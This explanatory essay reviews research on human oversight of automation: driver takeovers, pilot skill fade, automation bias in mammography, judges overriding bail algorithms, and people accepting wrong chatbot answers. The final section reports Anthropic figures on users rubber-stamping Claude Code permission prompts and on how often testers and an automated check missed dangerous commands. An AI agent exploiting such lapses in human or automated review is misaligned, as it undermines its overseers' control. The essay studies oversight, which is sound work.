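Premise 3 is about *situation awareness*, psychologists' term for knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the premise in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions with varying amounts of help from an expert system, a program that recommends decisions from stored rules. The system then failed and they had to decide alone.

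People who had left the decisions to the system took longer to decide after it failed than people who had worked by hand all along. They knew the basic facts of the task about as well, but understood less well what those facts meant for their goals. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to people watching decisions instead of making them. The results fit those from Volvo's test track, where drivers saw the obstacle but misjudged what they needed to do.

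If passivity is the cause, leaving people part of the work should help. Endsley and David Kaber tested this in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which compared arrangements between full human and full machine control in a simulated control task. People benefited most from having the machine carry out the actions while it worked, but they recovered better from its failures if they had been carrying out the actions themselves. Designers therefore face a trade-off, because the arrangement that performs best in normal operation can leave people least prepared for a failure.

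These experiments used simplified tasks and older, rule-based automation. The mechanism should still apply to a system that learns from data, since it depends on what the person was doing before taking over and not on how the machine reached its decisions. The size of the effect may well differ.

### Skills that last and skills that fade

The evidence on premise 4 is mixed. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could mostly still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. They lost track of their position without a moving map, were unsure of the next navigational step, and struggled to recognise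 and deal with failed instruments, a problem the crew of Air France 447 faced in 2009.

This partly contradicts Bainbridge, who expected physical skills to deteriorate, particularly fine control and timing, but it supports her point that people remember knowledge better when they use it often. Casner and colleagues found that pilots who let their minds wander while the automation flew did worse on the thinking tasks. But the researchers had not tested the same pilots years earlier, so they could not establish that automation had caused the weaknesses.

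*Flying the Needles* (2016), a larger study by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann, supports her on fine control. In it, 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Their precision ranged from nearly perfect to outside the accepted limits, and recent practice predicted it better than total flying experience did. A pilot can therefore keep the basic ability to fly the aircraft while losing some precision.

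Casner's finding that pilots were losing judgement is probably more relevant to present AI systems than the finding about manual skills. A bleed detector or a language model takes over judgement rather than manual work. However, evidence from pilots cannot show how fast a radiologist would lose judgement.

### Earlier warnings, manual practice and rehearsed failures

Earlier warnings have the most direct support. *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022) used the same obstacle scenario as the earlier Volvo experiments, but with a system that was fully responsible for driving until it issued a take-over request. Of the 33 drivers who used it, 17 received the request 9 seconds before they would reach the obstacle and 16 received it 18 seconds before. Before the request, they could read or use a tablet. Another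 15 drove with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front but leaves the steering to the driver.

Nobody crashed. The two groups that received a request went through much the same steps.

| Average time after the request | 9-second warning | 18-second warning |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the dashboard display | 0.8 s | 0.8 s |
| First hand on the wheel | 2.7 s | 2.7 s |
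| First look at the road ahead | 3.4 s | 2.9 s |
| System switched off | 4.4 s | 5.0 s |
| Eyes on the road from then on | 5.7 s | 9.3 s |

On average, drivers had a hand on the wheel before they looked at the road. Those with the early warning then had several more seconds to work out what was happening. They also swerved less sharply, with a peak sideways acceleration of 1.5 m/s², compared with 2.5 for the late warning and 2.1 for cruise control. One driver in the early group had both feet up on the seat and was holding a phone and a notebook when the request came, and she had time to put everything away.

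None of the 33 drivers in one study crashed, compared with 21 of 76 in the other, but drivers were not randomly assigned to the two studies. The participants in the later study were all Volvo employees, and they switched the system off by pressing two buttons, which made it clear to them that they were now driving. By the 3/*p* rule, 33 drivers without a crash rule out only crash rates above about 9%.

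A warning also helps only if the system detects that it needs help. In the 2018 experiments, the car did not detect the obstacle, so it could not warn the driver.

Periodic manual control is one remedy that does not depend on a warning. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested a similar idea in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996). Participants in a flight simulation monitored an automated engine display while doing two other tasks, and at first they missed many of the automation's failures. Some of them then ran the engine task by hand for ten minutes. After the automation took over again, this group detected significantly more failures than participants who had never had manual control. The gain was in attention and was measured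 within a single experiment, so it does not show that ten minutes of practice preserves a skill for years.

Rehearsing failures seems to work better than describing them. The Volvo drivers knew in principle that the car might not avoid an object in the lane, but more than a quarter still crashed. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to manage a simulated process plant with a program that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced wrong diagnoses in training checked later ones more thoroughly, though still not completely. In the driving experiments, the second takeover was one second faster than the first, and a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres in that time. The improvement may come partly from practice with the controls and partly from knowing what to expect.

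Rehearsal has limits because trainers cannot simulate faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies for diagnosis rather than fixed responses. She also advised against making the real system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She did not think a person could help at all with failures that develop within a few seconds. In her view, a process that can fail this quickly needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

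### Surprise in the laboratory and on the road

Only five of the 129 experiments in the meta-analysis used a real car. Simulators let researchers stage the same emergency for every driver without hurting anyone, but participants know they are in an experiment and that something will probably happen. In 92 of the experiments, the same people went through more than one condition. Drivers took over about half a second faster when they could anticipate a request, and a full second faster when they had previous experience. The average of 2.72 seconds may therefore underestimate how long a driver surprised by a real failure would need.

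Other features of simulators could push the average the other way. A driver who knows she cannot be hurt has less reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues therefore trust the direction of the effects, such as the delay from holding a phone, more than the exact times. Test tracks are more realistic, but few studies use them, and those studies have small samples. For *Automation Aftereffects*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues tested 17 drivers on a track because nobody knew how far the simulator findings applied to real driving.

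Neither setting can reproduce how rare real failures are. Suppose a car needs its driver to step in without a warning once every 20,000 kilometres. At an average of 50 km/h, she would supervise it for 400 hours between failures, which is longer than researchers can keep a volunteer in a simulator and 800 times the half-hour before the obstacle on Volvo's track. By then she would have far more reason to trust the car, and might have stopped supervising it.

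Rare lapses by drivers are as hard to measure as rare failures by machines. Each driver could also provide only one trial, because after the first emergency she would expect another.

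## Experiments on correcting a machine's decisions

A radiologist reviewing a detector's result has more time than a driver taking over from a car, but she must still judge whether the result is right. Long before hospitals had AI, psychologists were debating when an expert should overrule a formula. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl imagined a formula that gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula.

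The broken leg is a good reason to override the formula because it is certain, almost settles the question, and happens too rarely for the formula to include. Radiologists sometimes know such facts. For example, a radiologist who knows that a patient was injected with contrast dye before a head scan may realise that the bright patch the software flagged as blood is dye.

Meehl himself co-wrote the standard reply, *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), with Robyn Dawes and David Faust. They reviewed comparisons of experts and formulas, and concluded that experts who are free to overrule a formula see too many exceptions and make more wrong changes than right ones. In one study they discuss, a rule for diagnosing progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence tests was right in 83% of cases. Experienced clinicians were right in 58% on their own and 75% when they saw the rule's answer.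 For inexperienced clinicians, the figures were 63% and 68%.

The rule helped both groups, but they would have done better by following it every time. Because the rule was wrong in 17% of cases, they had to be about five times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one for their review to break even, and they fell short of that ratio.

William Grove and colleagues' *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000) combined 136 studies and found formulas about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Experts did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview, where they might have learned an unusual fact that the formula didn't include. But most of these experts worked without seeing the formula's answer, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well people override a formula. The formulas were also simple, and people might work better with modern AI.

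### Comparing the pair with its better half

The largest test of that possibility before language models became common is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

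People with AI did better than people alone, with a Hedges' *g* of 0.64. Hedges' *g* divides the gap between two average scores by the spread of the scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted person beat about 74% of unassisted people. But people with AI did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

| Combination compared with the better of person and AI | *g* | 95% interval |
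|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People were better than the AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| The AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something, such as text or an image | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |

The gain in creative tasks could be due to chance, because it is based on only 34 results. The effect of relative ability is much clearer, and Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate it with an experiment that used the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%.

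These totals limit the possible values of the catch rate, *d*, and the false override rate, *f*. With the birds, review cut the AI's error rate from 27% to 10%, so people must have corrected at least 63% of its errors and wrongly overridden at most 14% of its correct answers. With the hotel reviews, people wrongly overrode at least 5% of the correct answers and corrected too few errors to make up for it.

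Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to follow the AI. A simpler explanation is that a weaker AI leaves more errors to correct. This may explain part of the overall pattern, but not the difference between the bird and hotel review results, because the AI's error rate was the same in both tasks.

Comparing people and software working together with the better of the two alone is a demanding test. An organisation may not know in advance whether its staff or its software is better, and the law may not let it use the software alone. In those cases, the gain over unaided people is the more useful figure. But the negative result against the better of the two means that experiments rarely reached what Gaube and colleagues call synergy, the most demanding aim of oversight.

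### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Researchers can plant wrong suggestions to see what people do when the machine is wrong, which Vaccaro and colleagues' averages do not show. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this with 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, and for each one saw a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The system was fictitious, so the results do not depend on any generation of AI. Its first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

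AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) compares inexperienced radiologists, who had worked for 2.8 years on average, with very experienced ones, who had worked for 15.2. When the AI's suggestion was right, the inexperienced group rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly and the very experienced group 82.3%. When it was wrong, these figures dropped to 19.8% and 45.5%, so experience helped, but the very experienced group still got more than half of these mammograms wrong.

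Subtraction gives false override rates of 20.3% for the inexperienced radiologists and 17.7% for the very experienced ones. If the AI errs on 30% of mammograms, as it did on the last 40, following it blindly gives the same error rate. With these override rates, review by inexperienced radiologists would raise the error rate to 38%, and review by very experienced ones would lower it to 29%.

The radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so nobody knows how many they would have misread without one. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also cautions that the radiologists were responding to a simulated product rather than a tool in clinical use.

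In July 2026, AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reported a British experiment that avoids both problems. Ten specialists read 60 mammograms unaided and, six weeks later, read them again with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. On 14 cancers that the tool missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, describes what appears to be the same experiment, carried out in 2024 and 2025 with readers who had a median of 14 years' experience.

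Eye-tracking suggested that the readers searched those mammograms slightly less thoroughly with the tool, making 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47. The change is small for such a large drop in detection, so some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it.

Readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy mammograms that the tool had wrongly marked, compared with 21% when they had read the same images unaided. The marks came with scores, and low scores may have reassured the readers. In one example, the tool marked three areas of a healthy mammogram and scored none above 35%. Six of the ten readers had raised a false alarm without the tool, but only two did so with it.

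People follow bad advice more often in some experiments than in others. In a Milan study summarised in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists accepted deliberately wrong recommendations in about a third of cases, far less often than in the Cologne study by Dratsch and colleagues. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports that false alarms cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63% to 23%, but left very experienced readers' ratings unchanged at 63%. Each of these percentages comes from only 30 readings.

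### Radiologists who trusted the AI too little

Radiologists can also give AI too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays from 324 patients. Some X-rays came with an AI's estimate of the probability of disease, some with the patient's clinical history, some with both and some with neither. The AI was an image classifier from 2019, trained on about 250,000 X-rays. The researchers took the average opinion of five specialists as the correct answer.

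The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its estimates, they moved their own about 18% closer to the AI's, but their average accuracy did not improve. Their accuracy rose when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and fell when the AI was uncertain.

Clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. The AI did not have this history, so the result supports Meehl's point that people can have useful information that the machine lacks. The benefit may be somewhat overstated, because the five specialists also had the history when they set the standard.

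Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lack of benefit from the AI to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's estimates too little weight compared with their own, and they treated those estimates as independent evidence even though both were based on the same X-ray.

As an example of the second mistake, suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease before anyone looks at the X-ray, and a shadow on it raises that to 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. The AI also reports 75% because of the same shadow. Its report adds no evidence, so the radiologist should stay at 75%. If she treats it as new evidence, she triples the odds again, to 9 to 1, and becomes 90% sure.

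Agarwal and colleagues prove that giving an AI's estimate too little weight cannot by itself make the AI's assistance harmful, because a person who moves only part of the way towards useful evidence still gains something. But counting the same evidence twice can leave her worse off than if she had never seen the estimate. Simply telling radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore correct the first mistake but could make the second worse.

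The proposed solution is to stop showing radiologists the AI's estimate in most cases. A computer would use the estimate to send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see the estimate. Few cases would go to a radiologist who has to combine the estimate with their own judgment. If radiologists learned to combine the two correctly, many more cases should go to radiologists with AI assistance.

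### Language models and cognitive surrender

Unlike a bleed detector, which marks a spot or gives a number, a language model gives an answer with reasons in fluent prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that such prose makes people more likely to accept errors, but found no direct test. Experiments with language models can at least show whether people still accept errors.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments run at the Wharton School in Pennsylvania, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. Participants could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer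 to others, each time with a short justification.

In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, those with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. People with the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77 out of 100 compared with 65, although about half of its answers were wrong.

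Shaw and Nave define *cognitive surrender* as adopting an AI's answer without critically evaluating it. They contrast it with offloading, in which a person deliberately hands part of a task to a tool but still thinks about the result. Across all three experiments, when participants consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they adopted that answer 73.2% of the time, found the right one 19.7% of the time, and gave a different wrong one 7.1% of the time.

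These figures do not establish that 73% of people stopped thinking, because the puzzles are designed to mislead and more than half of the unaided answers were wrong too. Someone could check the chatbot's answer, make the usual mistake and agree with it. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of the chatbot's influence, and it is much smaller than 73%. Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents the findings as important for managers, but staff who know their field may resist errors that fool people in a puzzle.

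The same results also show why assistance can help people who rarely correct it. Suppose the chatbot is right on a share *a* of puzzles and people behave as they did in the first experiment. They would then solve

0.315 + 0.395*a*

of the puzzles. This beats unaided people if *a* is above 36%, and beats the chatbot alone if *a* is below 52%. The pair does better than both only in the narrow range between, and a more accurate chatbot would do better without them. Vaccaro and colleagues found much the same pattern in their meta-analysis.

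In a medical experiment, doctors who could use a language model scored lower than the model did alone. Ethan Goh and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024) tested 50 doctors on written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors who could use GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the group with only conventional resources.

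In an update limited to generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, with small human checks. The 2024 result showed the same pattern in almost entirely different experiments, so it is less likely that the agents' mistakes produced it.

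### Break-even error rates

Human review helps only when the machine's error rate is above *f*/(*d* + *f*), where *d* is the share of the machine's errors that reviewers correct and *f* is the share of its correct decisions that they wrongly override.

| Reviewers | Catch rate | False override rate | Review helps only if the machine's error rate is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 51% |
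| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 43% |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 28% |
| Shaw and Nave: first experiment | 20.2%* | 7.3% | 27% |
| Third experiment, no rewards or feedback | 20.0%* | 12.4% | 38% |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 42.3%* | 7.8% | 16% |

*This is the share of wrong answers that people rejected. Some people then gave another wrong answer, so the true catch rate is lower and the break-even error rate is higher.

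The best bleed detector in Stockholm erred on 1.4% of scans, far below every figure in the table's last column. But people would probably override such a reliable detector less often than the table suggests. In the Moscow study, the false override rate was only about 0.5%.

People probably catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for tools in cluttered images, without any AI. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers who make an AI wrong in 30% or 50% of trials, to collect enough errors to study, may therefore overestimate the share of errors people would catch in ordinary work.

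### After people see the machine fail

In the mammogram experiment, people relied too much on a machine that had just been right ten times in a row. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found the opposite with a simple statistical model rather than AI. In several of their experiments, participants used business students' applications to predict how well the students would do. Some first saw the model's predictions and how the students had actually done. All then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's next predictions or on a person's, usually their own.

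The model was the better choice because human errors in these experiments were 15% to 29% larger than the model's. In the first experiment, about two-thirds of participants who had not seen the model perform chose it, compared with about a quarter of those who had. Many avoided it even after seeing it outperform a person. Participants lost confidence in the model faster than in people who had made mistakes of a similar size.

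In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same researchers let people adjust a model's output. Participants predicted pupils' percentile ranks in a maths test and knew that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Of those who had to accept its predictions unchanged, 32% chose to use the model, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles. In another experiment, a limit of 2 percentiles worked almost as well as a limit of 10.

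Letting people make only small adjustments to a model's output limits the damage they can do and makes them more willing to use the model. But it would also prevent the large correction needed when the model doesn't account for a decisive fact, such as a broken leg. Small adjustments are impossible when the choice is binary, such as whether to report a bleed.

Whether people trust a machine too much or too little seems to depend less on how often it fails than on whether they learn of its failures. In the first Wharton experiment, about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, but nobody told the participants which ones. Their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose. The Volvo drivers had watched the car drive almost perfectly for half an hour before they met the obstacle. In Dietvorst's experiments, by contrast, participants saw every error as soon as the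 result came in.

A radiologist could therefore develop both kinds of misplaced trust, distrusting the software's alarms and relying too much on it when it flags nothing. She discovers a false alarm whenever she opens a flagged scan and finds no blood, but she may never hear about a bleed that she and the software both missed.

People who learn of a machine's errors do not always reject it altogether. In the third Wharton experiment, some of the 450 participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the others, and also rejected fewer of its right answers. They probably did not become averse to the chatbot partly because they could check each puzzle with a little arithmetic. Dietvorst's participants could not check in advance how a student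 would do, so they had no good way to tell which of the model's predictions to reject.

### Which remedies improve judgement

In the Wharton experiment, rewards combined with feedback raised the catch rate and lowered the false override rate. Shaw and Nave did not test rewards and feedback separately, so either could be responsible. Time pressure lowered the catch rate, and people given 30 seconds for each puzzle corrected only 6.2% of the wrong answers they received.

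The evidence that explanations help is weaker. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect of explanations on combined performance. In the 2026 update, people gained more from AI that explained its answers, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways. Gagan Bansal and colleagues' *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) showed how explanations can do harm. It used AI systems that classified reviews and answered law-school admission questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, which lowers both *d* and *f*.

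Displays of the AI's confidence had no significant effect in the 2024 meta-analysis either. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020) found that such a display made people rely on a machine-learning model more when its confidence was high and less when it was low, but did not make their decisions more accurate. People may be no more accurate than the AI in the cases where its confidence is low. In the chest X-ray experiment, seeing an uncertain estimate made radiologists less accurate.

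Asking people to decide before they see the output is meant to reduce automation bias, but experiments have had mixed results. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that this and similar ways of forcing people to think reduced their acceptance of wrong advice from a simulated AI, compared with showing them explanations. People least liked the designs that worked best. *Who Goes First?* (2022), by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, studied 19 veterinary radiologists using an AI tool. Those who recorded an opinion first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. In one part of the chest X-ray experiment, 35 radiologists assessed every case without the AI before they saw its estimate. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that the order affected the quality of diagnosis.

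Airport security has long used planted errors, with X-ray machines inserting pictures of weapons into images of real bags. Their effect on the review of AI output is less certain. The closest evidence comes from a process-plant experiment and from visual search. In the process-plant experiment, Bahner and colleagues found that people who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later ones more carefully. In visual search, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback reduced misses when targets became rare again. They attributed most of the extra misses with rare targets to people demanding more evidence before reporting one, so the practice may also increase false alarms.

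An organisation already knows the answer to any case it plants, so it can tell reviewers straight away whether they were right. If it planted correct outputs too, it could measure both *d* and *f* among its own staff. Too many planted errors would lead reviewers to think the system is worse than it is, and reviewing each one takes time away from real cases.

Dividing the task may work better than improving the review. In the 2026 update, experiments in which people and AI handled different parts of a task showed larger gains over people alone, and better results compared with whichever of the two did better alone. This association doesn't prove that dividing the task caused the gains. Only 3 of the 106 earlier experiments had assigned separate parts to the person and the AI in advance, and their average gain was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

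## What deployed systems show about human intervention

Participants in an experiment usually know they are being studied, and the researchers decide how often the machine is wrong. Records of real use avoid both problems, but they don't include the right answers, so an analyst has to work out afterwards whether an override was right, often from data that the override itself affected. Two studies of American public agencies handled this difficulty differently and reached conclusions that seem to conflict.

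### Risk scores that a fault had made wrong

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect need an investigation. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, which software calculates from public records about the people involved. If the score for a child's risk of removal from home is 18 or more, the software labels the call a "mandatory screen-in". A worker needs a supervisor's approval to close such a call.

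A fault discovered later had made some database queries return zeros, so staff had seen wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores for 11,802 calls and compared the staff's decisions with both the displayed and the corrected scores.

Staff referred for investigation 66% of the calls labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those given the label by mistake. They did better when the displayed score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they referred almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. After visiting these families, social workers offered services to more than half of those whose scores should have been higher and 15% of the others.

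Staff therefore rejected 43% of the wrong labels and up to 34% of the correct ones. A "correct" label means only that the software did its calculation properly, not that a child was in danger, so these rates do not show that staff were poor at recognizing danger. A family with a long history in the records can score 19 even when the call is about something trivial, and closing that call may be the right decision. The study uses the corrected score as a stand-in for the truth, which is its main source of bias. The results of the visits are a better test, but they exist only for families that staff chose to investigate.

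The staff could have gotten these results without noticing the fault. They had taken the call and could open the county's records, which still contained the correct entries. Anyone who relied partly on the call and the records would have departed from a wrong score more often than from a right one. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the result was due partly to this access and partly to the staff having learned the job before the software existed. They leave open whether people hired later would do as well.

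### Judges who overrode a working algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large city in the eastern United States. Software scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode the recommendation in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants the software recommended for release and released 54% of those it recommended for detention.

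A strict judge sees less misconduct than a lenient one simply because she releases fewer people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 83% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have occurred if the court had instead released the 83% with the lowest risk scores.

Judges had detained some of those low-scoring defendants, so nobody could observe how they would have behaved if released. To estimate this, the researchers used the court's rota, which assigned defendants to judges roughly at random, so every judge saw a similar mix of people. They plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people she released, then extended the resulting line to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. For the whole sample, this gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7%. They repeated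 the process for groups of defendants below different risk scores to estimate the algorithm's results at every release rate they needed.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct among people released by 2.4 percentage points. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges chose their overrides no better than chance.

These figures depend heavily on the extended lines. Without the random assignment, the same court records would fit any share of underperforming judges from 0% to 98%. Several ways of drawing the lines gave similar results, so the broad finding is fairly secure. The method also assumes that judges have only the legal goal of releasing most people while preventing misconduct. A judge who released a defendant out of pity would count as unskilled, although Angelova and colleagues found similar results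 for different groups of defendants and types of misconduct.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who appeared similar. They seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise for a court to identify the best 10% and let only them override the algorithm.

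### Why hotline staff and judges might differ

Both results can be true because the studies made different comparisons. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether people depart more often from a faulty score than from a sound one, while Angelova and colleagues tested whether people improve on a sound one. The Allegheny staff might also have done worse than a score without the fault, and the judges might have ignored a score that a database error had made meaningless.

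Whether a person can catch an error also depends on the kind of error. If a system shows zero earlier investigations and the records list three, a person can find the mistake by checking, just as she could find out about Meehl's broken leg. But no one can be sure whether a defendant will miss a hearing in two months, so a judge can't tell a wrong prediction from a right one when she makes her decision.

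Hotline staff also had more information than the judges, including the call and the full records, and a supervisor had to approve overrides of the most serious labels. The judges mostly decided from a short report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and they needed nobody's approval. Having to persuade a supervisor may discourage weak overrides, but neither study tested this.

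Incentives can change how often people override a system without making them any better at it. Albright, an economist, compared Kentucky bail cases in which judges received recommendations with cases in which they did not. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, perhaps because a judge who has followed the software is less exposed to blame if the defendant commits a crime. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote and returned to normal soon afterwards, but defendants' misconduct hardly changed.

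### How often people stop software agents

Good and bad reviewers can override a system equally often, so an override rate is weak evidence of how well people review. Most of the public figures on software agents are rates of this kind. The most detailed come from Anthropic and cover Claude Code, its own agent for writing and running software, but outsiders cannot check these figures.

By default at the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action, but users could let it approve everything automatically. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users did this in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from the moment the agent starts work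 until it stops.)

Anthropic interprets this as people switching from checking every step to watching for trouble. That may be right, but some of the increase could come from how the product works. Someone who reviews each step can refuse a bad one, which would not count as an interruption, while someone who has switched off the approval prompts can only interrupt. The data also cover only people who had signed up since September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was an unusually heavy user and may have supervised the agent differently from the start.

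People often interrupt an agent for reasons other than overriding an error. In 32% of cases they wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others had got enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. These percentages depend on Anthropic's own model, which sorted the reasons into categories.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a perfect reviewer might also have approved 97%. The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work. A plan arrives once and describes the whole job, while the prompts arrive dozens or hundreds of times a day. People may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, which has nothing to do with safety.

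To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, an automated check that blocks risky actions, and it stopped 89% of them.

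| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The second column gives a rough idea of how useful these testers would have been as a backup for the automated check. They caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it missed, or about 5%, which would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The commands the check missed were also harder than average for people to recognise. The same kind of overlap in failures makes a second program written for the same job less useful as a backup.

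The testers were probably less careful than a developer at work would be, because they were not working on their own projects and would lose nothing if a command deleted something. But real users grow tired of prompts too, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. The company was arguing for a new default when it published these results, and it did not report how often testers or the check stopped harmless commands. Without those figures, nobody can calculate whether either form of review passes the break-even test.

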